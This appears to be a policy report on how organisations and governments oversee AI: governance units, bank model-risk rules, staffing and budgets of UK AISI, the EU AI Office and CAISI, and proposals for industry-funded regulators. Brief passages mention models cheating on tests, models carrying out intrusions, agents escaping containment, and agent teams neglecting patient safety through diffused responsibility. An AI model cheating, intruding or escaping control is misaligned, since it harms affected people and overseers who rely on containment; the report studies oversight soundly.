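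Staff also need an obvious place to report problems, and the unit needs a contact at the vendor who will act on them. The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory once its postponed rules for high-risk uses take effect. Organisations that use AI in these ways will have to keep logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise the system. If it appears dangerous, they will have to suspend its use and tell the vendor and the authorities.

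Finally, a named person, with a deputy, must be able to switch the system off without asking the department that benefits from it. The American trading firm Knight Capital had no clear procedure for responding when its trading software, which did not use AI, went wrong in 2012. The software sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers made the fault worse while trying to fix it. A hospital also needs a way to keep working after the switch-off, such as returning to handwritten summaries, and should rehearse it.

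### How banks check their models

Banks have the longest experience of this work, because they have used statistical models for decades to approve loans and estimate losses. American regulators issued detailed guidance in 2011 on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

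The central idea is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. These people belong to the second of the three lines of defence and normally validate a model before the bank first uses it.

Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The validators first check whether its design and data suit the bank's customers. They then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 320 did, the bank may need to adjust or replace it. The bank keeps monitoring the model after approval, because a recession or a new kind of customer can make a good model unreliable.

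Even if the vendor keeps its code and training data secret, the regulators encourage the bank to learn how the model works, validate it and track its results. If the bank urgently needs a model that nobody has validated, it can restrict the model's use and watch it more closely.

The new guidance is looser than the old. In 2011 the regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year. Now the frequency depends on the model and its use, and a bank may do little more than list and monitor the models that matter least. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

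The regulators' guidance on model risk also excludes generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about agents for themselves.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's new term for AI, introduced a framework for examiners. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even if the technology is simple. A basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

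Banks don't have to follow the framework, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework shows banks what examiners may ask about, such as who is accountable for an agent and how the bank would suspend it. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a similar list of questions from their umbrella group, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). So a bank that deploys an agent today faces questions from examiners but has few specific rules to follow.

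### Chief AI officers and the Defense Department's team

American federal agencies generally must have a chief AI officer and list their uses of AI every year, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. In December 2023 the office counted about 1,200 current and planned uses, but found that some lists were incomplete or inaccurate. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them.

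In April 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet them. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard but has to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office. The same officer is supposed to promote the use of AI, which makes it awkward to refuse a popular system.

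The Defense Department's arrangement has a similar tension. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) puts the department's chief digital and AI officer in charge of a team that sets standards for assessing the models the department uses, but is also meant to help it develop or buy models quickly. The team's members come from the armed services, the military commands and the offices responsible for technology and purchasing.

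Congress set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for creating the team and 1 June 2027 for finishing its assessment framework. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The team closes at the end of 2030, and another part of the department takes over its duties.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions. A targeting tool with 50 users would therefore not require the compulsory assessment, even if its mistakes could kill people. The team must also design a process for approving particular uses, which could cover such a tool, but the section gives the team no express power to switch off a system.

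### Where the units sit and who staffs them

The most detailed survey is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered it in spring 2024, and 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance, the usual corporate name for this kind of oversight. Half of the staff responsible sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The survey probably overstates the role of privacy staff because a privacy association ran it.

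Most teams were small. Organisations expected to need an average of 9.8 people on the work over the following year, but a few very large companies raised that average. Most organisations (78%) expected to need ten or fewer. These people may also have other jobs. Only 18% of respondents thought the budget was sufficient.

Some companies bring together people from several professions to oversee AI. At Boston Consulting Group, specialists in engineering, information security, data protection, law and risk assess projects and record their findings in a shared tool. A council of senior executives reviews and advises on every high-risk use. The advisory firm Kroll has a working group that includes lawyers, data scientists, forensic experts and sales staff.

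Those staffing figures predate the rapid spread of agents. Newer surveys contain less about headcount, but they don't suggest that the units have caught up. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Privacy teams often take on AI oversight too. State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem* cites a McKinsey survey of about 500 organisations, in which the average score for how developed their practices were was 2.3 out of 4, up from 2.0 a year earlier.

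### A firm with 200 AI systems

Suppose a firm uses 200 AI systems and grades 15 as high-risk, 60 as medium and 125 as low. The table shows how many working days a year its oversight unit might need. The task times are assumptions, since no standard figures exist.

| Work | Days a year |
|---|---|
| 15 high-risk systems: a full validation (20 days), four log reviews (2 days each) and three checks after vendor updates (4 days each) | 600 |
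| 60 medium-risk systems: a validation every second year (6 days) and a yearly log review (1 day) | 240 |
| 125 low-risk systems: a yearly check of about two hours | 31 |
| 40 proposals for new systems, at 2 days each | 80 |
| 50 reports of problems, at 1 day each | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,001** |

If each reviewer has 200 days a year left after holidays, training and meetings, the firm needs five reviewers. With a head of unit and someone to maintain the inventory, the unit has seven people. They could share an on-call rota with the IT security team, so that somebody can switch off a system at night.

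Grading the systems by risk saves most of the money, because giving all 200 the high-risk treatment would take 8,000 days, or 40 reviewers. The estimate also depends on how often vendors update their systems. If they updated the high-risk ones monthly instead of three times a year, the extra checks would take 540 days, or almost three more reviewers.

Validating high-risk systems every two years would save only 150 days. Some regulators would accept that schedule. The OCC, for example, doesn't require annual validation at community banks, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. A small clinic with ten AI tools couldn't justify a department. It would probably give the job to an existing manager and pay outsiders to test its riskiest tools.

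### Teams of agents need someone in charge

An organisation that checks each agent separately can still miss what happens when agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

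It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Teams of a project manager and eight coders generally put less weight on safety than a single agent did. The team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but only about 1 point lower with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

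Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the harm they did notice. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

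Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average. Having the project manager write a safety specification raised it by 15, and doing both raised it by 32. In a second task, building a news recommender, naming a safety lead alone gave uneven results, but doing both was again the most reliable.

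All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. Catching more sepsis patients also meant spending more on treatment. Still, a deployer can copy the arrangement cheaply by making one agent responsible for the whole result and one employee responsible for that agent.

### Do these departments only produce paperwork?

A department can complete all its paperwork without making the AI systems any safer. In a survey for Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, 75% of practitioners agreed that their organisation had clearly documented its expectations of them on AI, but 69% found those expectations hard to turn into decisions. Zapier benefits from this finding because it sells software with AI controls, but the GAO's experience with federal inventories is consistent with it.

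The sepsis experiment also gives the objection some support. The written specification helped by making the agents more cautious, but it didn't make them test the whole program or discover harm more often. The safety lead did, having both the job of checking and the power to make changes.

Some paperwork is necessary. A hospital, for example, needs an inventory of its AI systems to tell which wards use a faulty model, and logs to find the patients affected. But every extra form gives busy employees a reason to use a private chatbot account, where the unit can't see what they do.

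Managers can check whether the unit changes anything by counting the proposals it refused or altered and the faults it found before a customer or patient did. But a unit that refuses nothing may still have persuaded people to drop bad ideas early. A drill gives clearer evidence, because if the named person can't stop a high-risk system within minutes during a planned exercise, the written procedure is unlikely to work in an emergency.

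## Who works in these units, and can they hire the people they need?

A unit gains little from the legal power to inspect a model unless its staff can carry out the inspection, which takes people from several professions. Evaluation researchers design the tests and decide what the results mean. Software engineers build the systems that run thousands of test attempts. Security engineers build the simulated networks that a model tries to break into, and make sure it can't escape. Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, which most programmers can't do.

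A testing institute can manage with those people and some policy staff, who explain the findings to ministers and deal with other governments. A regulator also needs lawyers to draft demands that will stand up in court, and investigators to check what a developer's employees say against the company's records. The EU AI Office divides most of this work between two units. One covers regulation and compliance, including investigations and sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A safety unit deals with the dangers of the most advanced models.

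### Staff and budgets

The latest available figures come from different months, and some of them conflict.

| | Staff | Technical staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 100 (July 2026) | £60 million for 2026–27, before an increase announced in October 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 (June 2026) | No total available | €46.5 million (figure reported in September 2025, period unclear) |
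| The office's safety unit | 36 to just over 40 (June to September 2026) | Most of the unit | No separate figure |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026) | No total available | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |

DSIT (2025) allocated UK AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, to maintain its current operations. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* raised the first figure to £69 million, so the budget fell by 13% in 2026–27. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread evenly over the three years to 2029–30, this would raise the annual budget by two-thirds, to £100 million.

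Estimates of the gap between Britain and the United States differ mainly because of a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, counting only the $10 million a year that the center is allocated. Transformer says the UK has almost six times as much. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the center receives over two years. At $1.34 to the pound, both ratios are easy to reproduce:

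£60 million ≈ $80 million, and $80 million ÷ $10 million = 8

£66 million ≈ $88 million, and $88 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9

The second calculation uses the older British budget. With £60 million and the loan included, the ratio is about 5.4. None of these figures includes the October increase.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would raise the American center's funding to $20 million. An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million, but a House procedural rule kept supporters from adding more than $20 million to the later one. The center's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If that comparison uses the British total of 250, the American center has fewer than about 85 people.

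In Brussels, the main disagreement is over the size of the safety unit. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen said the unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Stan counted 36 in late July, and a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, gave a figure of about 40 in September. Departures or different ways of counting contract staff could explain the gap.

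The safety and compliance units had a combined 71 staff at the end of July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The rest of the office's staff work in areas such as research and innovation. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis puts the number at about 40 but says the posts should become available during 2027, so the office will spend its first months of enforcement without them.

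### Pay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year (roughly $87,000 to $195,000), according to its August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. These figures combine a civil-service salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles pay, adding £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension.

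The EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and its staff pay little tax, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and a few packages have been worth hundreds of millions. A million dollars is about eight times the AI Office's top advertised salary and five times the top British salary.

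No government will close that pay gap, but some people accept the lower pay. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, is head of AI safety at the American center. The AI Office's safety unit has hired from Google. UK AISI attracts recruits by offering early access to several companies' models, freedom from product deadlines and influence over government policy.

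These are well-known researchers, and some may already have earned enough to take a pay cut. A unit also needs security engineers, and for one in their thirties with a mortgage, the difference between £95,000 and £145,000 could decide whether they apply. The American center has also lost staff and has no permanent leader. Transformer suggests that writing the center into law would give it the stability to attract more talent.

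### Why Britain hired faster than the EU

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June. The office took about two years to reach that number. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted around 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act. Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act. By his count, the UK institute, which had no law to enforce, already had more than 150 people at the time.

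Pay is part of the explanation. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from private companies. UK AISI can exempt technical jobs from the framework that normally sets pay for the British government's digital specialists.

The Commission also recruits from a smaller pool, because its staff must be EU citizens and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. A Canadian expert in AI-assisted hacking would be ineligible even if they were the best candidate, and a German one might be passed over if the shortlist already included several Germans. UK AISI says it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

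EU recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in September 2025. By the end of July 2026, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. Applicants for the British programme manager's job also face a lengthy process, with a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews, but the institute reviews applications as they arrive instead of waiting for the deadline.

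London has an advantage over Brussels because many AI researchers already live there. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said European experts tend to move to the United States or cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. At least two AI Office staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, though the office has also recruited a researcher from the institute.

British ministers freed UK AISI from much ordinary civil-service procedure. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, compares it to "great startups within government". It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

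The EU could copy some of the British approach. It can't base the AI Office in London, and changing the citizenship rule would be difficult, but the Commission could shorten its recruitment process and create a better-paid grade for technical specialists. Some of the British advantage comes from having a simpler job. A research institute doesn't need many lawyers or formal procedures, and would hire more slowly if it had to enforce a law.

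### Clearance and borrowed experts

Work on weapons and cyberattacks often involves secret information, so many staff need security clearance. The programme manager at UK AISI must pass SC clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The institute sponsors the application, but the residence rule limits who benefits from its open nationality policy. An American researcher who moved to London last year may be eligible for only some jobs.

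A unit that can't hire an expert permanently can sometimes borrow one through a secondment, in which their employer lends them for a fixed period and usually takes them back afterwards. UK AISI accepts people on secondment, and its parent department has an Expert Exchange Programme and a separate team that recruits AI specialists, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). A secondment can bring in up-to-date knowledge within weeks, but the expert leaves just after learning the job. Borrowing an expert from an AI developer also creates a conflict of interest.

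The EU also relies on part-time advisers. In June 2026 it appointed 60 people to the AI Act's scientific panel for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can spot dangers and criticise methods, but it can't replace full-time staff who know a case in detail and are available even at weekends if an AI agent escapes containment.

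### Computing, and AI as an assistant

Salaries aren't the only large expense. In the briefing reported by MLex, UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Suppose a unit gives each model 50 hard tasks, tries each task 10 times and allows 50 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model costs:

50 × 10 × 50 × $5 = $125,000

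Thirty models would cost $3.75 million, which is a quarter of the American center's 2026 funding but about 5% of UK AISI's. Developers may let a government test their models for free, as Anthropic did for METR, but someone still has to pay for the computers when the unit tests a model that anyone can download.

Units can use AI to save some staff time. A model can write test software, send thousands of prompts, grade simple answers and search transcripts for signs of cheating. UK AISI says in its job advert that it prefers applicants who are willing to use AI tools, including coding agents, in their daily work. In a survey, 57% of staff in the institute's parent department said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. An hour is less than 3% of a normal working week, but evaluators could save far more because they spend much of their time on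 code.

Frontier models are the best tools for checking other frontier models, but they come from the companies being examined. An AI grader may also miss the same things as the model it is grading. A careful unit would use graders from more than one developer, leave decisions about whether a model is dangerous to its specialists, and have people recheck a sample of the results.

### How many people does the work take?

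Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and each one needs six evaluators for four weeks:

30 × 6 × 4 = 720 person-weeks

If each evaluator works 45 weeks a year, the unit needs 16 evaluators, not counting staff for investigations or enforcement. It would test models faster than UK AISI, which had tested just over 30 by the end of 2025, about two years after it opened.

Sixteen is also an average, which assumes that the tests are spread evenly over the year, with two or three under way at any time. If five developers released models in the same month, the unit would need 30 evaluators at once or would have to shorten its tests. A biologist can't fill in for a security engineer when one group is overloaded.

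A regulator has much more to do than test new releases. The next table estimates how many staff an office like the EU's would need for frontier models. All the quantities are assumptions except the length of a company review, which comes from METR's work at Anthropic, where about two and a half people spent 11 weeks on a single subject.

| Work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Testing 30 releases, as above | 16 |
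| Building tests and running the computers: one engineer or researcher for each evaluator | 16 |
| Reviews inside 10 developers, twice a year, at 27.5 person-weeks each | 12 |
| Reading documents and incident reports from 30 developers, at 6 person-weeks each | 4 |
| Five investigations at any time, each with six lawyers, investigators and technical staff | 30 |
| Management, policy and security: one person for every four above | 20 |
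| **Total** | **98** |

The AI Office's safety and compliance units have 71 people, some of whom work on other parts of the Act. The posts planned for 2027 would bring the total to about 111, enough to cover this workload if nearly everyone worked on it.

Others want a much larger office. In 2024 Voss called for more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025, the number Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the EU's rules on online platforms. In a September 2026 letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand its enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Voss's figure covers both units, but the 36 people in the letter are usually counted in the safety unit alone.

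Neither number is excessive. If each test took eight weeks instead of four and the office ran ten investigations at once, the total in the table would rise from 98 to 175. The right size therefore depends heavily on how many companies the Commission is willing to investigate at once, which is a political choice. Hiring 124 more people by 2030 would mean adding about 30 a year, on top of replacing those who leave. The whole AI Office grew by only about 55 people between December 2024 and June 2026.

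### Could a small expert group be enough?

A unit needs fewer evaluators if the law makes developers pay for the tests and independent auditors carry them out. Drug regulation already divides the work in roughly this way. Suppose that two government evaluators spent two weeks checking each of the 30 audit reports, and that a team of six repeated the full four-week test for one release in five:

(30 × 2 × 2) + (6 × 6 × 4) = 264 person-weeks

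That is about six full-time evaluators instead of 16. Auditors could also pay their staff more than the civil service does and charge developers for the expense. Under a draft bill in Congress that took a similar approach, CAISI would license the auditors and frontier developers would have to hire one.

But somebody still has to do the other tests. Auditors would recruit from the same small group of experts as the government, and Christoph has pointed out that few of them are both qualified and independent of developers. Some tests are also hard to give to auditors because they depend on secret information about weapons.

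A small office can also lose the ability to tell good work from bad. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and a few dozen officials oversaw about 1,500 people at the company. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international review found that the agency had not known enough about the flight-control software involved. New York City's hiring law failed in a simpler way, because the city left the audits to private firms and mostly waited for complaints.

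UK AISI has found gaps in safeguards that developers' own teams had worked on. An office that only read the companies' reports might have missed those gaps, which is another reason for governments to keep testing models themselves.

A small group could therefore be enough for routine checks if it has at least two specialists in each field, repeats some tests without warning and can reject a bad audit. Investigations are harder to delegate, and several may be needed at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed intrusions by their models. If the EU's 36-person safety unit used six people as evaluators, six to build and run the tests, and seven for management and policy, the remaining 17 would be one short of the number needed for three six-person investigations.

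## How can a unit stay independent of politicians and of industry?

Expert staff are of little use if someone can suppress or soften their findings. Politicians can do this because they appoint a public unit's head and approve its budget. AI companies can do it if they pay for the unit, control its access to models, or offer its staff their next jobs.

### The American testing center in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall's reasons are not public, but Kahn (2026) writes in *A FINRA for AI?* that CAISI was thought to have lost influence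 in a struggle over which agencies would lead on AI. The head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

In June, while Fall was in charge, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why, ABC News reports.

The White House then became more involved in the center's daily work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked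 to report informally to a White House office.

There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a test result. But the center no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders could not tell if someone had.

Political influence can come from outside the formal reporting line. In May, President Trump called off the signing of his executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, who had already left his post as the White House's AI czar, had called the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. According to Tech Policy Press, Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory, even though the draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

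### The case for staying close to the president

A White House official defended the October move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The events of June support this, since CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models seem to have had little effect on the export controls. Supporters also hope that a center close to the president would get more attention and perhaps a larger budget.

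Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer, and the institute has more influence than its American counterpart. UK AISI still publishes research, including findings that embarrass developers. A unit can advise a political leader and keep control of its conclusions if the law separates the two roles. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, gets its money from the Treasury and works with Treasury officials every day. But a 2011 act gives it complete discretion over its forecasts and requires it to publish them, even when they disrupt the chancellor's plans.

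### The Hassabis and Bessent plans

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates. It rarely requires bribery, since officials may rely on companies for information, spend their days with company staff and gradually come to see problems as the companies do.

The risk is greatest when the industry pays for its own regulator. Demis Hassabis proposed such a body on 14 July 2026. AI companies would provide most of its money, because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would submit those models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States.

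Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects the U.S.-led global AI watchdog he has called for to write its first tests with developers' help and later create secret ones of its own. The secret tests matter for independence because a company that helped write a test could train its model to pass it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

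Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Its proposed regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, would help AI companies set the standards, according to Claims Journal. These firms could be a useful counterweight to the AI companies, since a bank loses money when a model helps someone break into its systems. The plan left open who would pay and what the tests would cover.

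Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted a clear timetable for making the reviews compulsory, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Neither plan has become law. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

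OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

| | Hassabis's plan | Bessent's plan | The companies' own body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | A federal agency | The SEC | None |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | Undecided | No public details |
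| Main task | Test models before release | Vet the safety of models | Support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors |
| Compulsory? | Later, once the tests work | Undecided | No |
| Status in autumn 2026 | Not adopted | Draft order stalled | In preparation |

The companies' body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, has no government supervisor to keep it honest, as a self-regulatory organisation was supposed to have. Its planners are also drawing on a very small group of people. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as an adviser to CAISI and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people on the list had not yet been approached. If Barnes took the post, she would be advising a body that accredits auditors while running an organisation that might want accreditation.

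A body captured by some companies can also be too strict with their competitors. The body would decide which models need assessment, and some people in the industry fear it will shut out rivals, especially open-source developers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a limited role for self-regulation but warns against a system that locks in a few incumbents at the public's expense.

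### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates a little over 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for them, but most rules take effect only if the SEC approves them. Its examiners inspect firms, and its disciplinary panels can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. A broker who loses can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

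According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

The courts have insisted that the SEC actually supervise FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 another court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar government review.

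FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers.

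An AI version of FINRA would be easier to capture. FINRA could lose almost any one member and carry on, but a body that five developers funded equally would lose a fifth of its income if one left, along with access to that company's models.

### Separating the money

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but not if companies simply pay for their own examination. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at CAISI's parent institute. In their Council on Foreign Relations piece, they warn that giving public governors a majority on the board isn't enough, because those governors' interests can change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

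One proposal would split the work into three parts with separate finances. One group would write the standards that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no industry money. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with long experience of secret defence work, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group.

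Letting companies pay for testing computers, but not for the work of defining "safe", limits their influence. A company can't easily sway test results by paying for the computer, but if it paid for the definition, it might get one that its model already meets.

The plan is less clear about who pays the evaluators, who are just as open to pressure. Under it, developers would make multi-year commitments that tie funding to model access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This would reduce a developer's leverage during the agreement but not when it came up for renewal. The plan also doesn't identify a source of neutral funding, which would probably have to come from taxpayers or foundations.

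### Ratings, aircraft and auditors

An examiner can lose its independence when the company it examines chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies such as Moody's to rate the mortgage securities they wanted to sell. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so an agency that demanded better evidence risked losing the customer. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and that it later downgraded 83% of them. Bad models and a falling housing market also contributed to those errors.

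Congress told the SEC to study a system that would assign credit rating agencies to securities, so that banks could no longer choose who rated them. The SEC never adopted one, and issuers still pay for most ratings. An AI regulator could avoid this conflict of interest more easily by assigning auditors from the start, before an auditing industry came to depend on being chosen by developers.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and were supposed to represent the FAA while doing so. From 2009 Boeing selected these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Congress required the FAA to approve new appointments and banned interference with the employees' work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reforms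 had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

A developer's safety team is in much the same position if a regulator relies on its test results. The regulator could approve the people who sign those results, but it would also have to repeat some of the tests as long as the developer sets those people's pay.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is the most encouraging of these precedents. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay most of its budget through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so an accounting firm can't punish the board by withholding money. Only two of its five members may be accountants.

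The board's inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, though they choose many of the riskier audits. But KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the board and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The board is also exposed to politics. The SEC appoints its members and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can dismiss them at will. It removed one chair in 2021, and another resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's chair.

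### Which protections would work?

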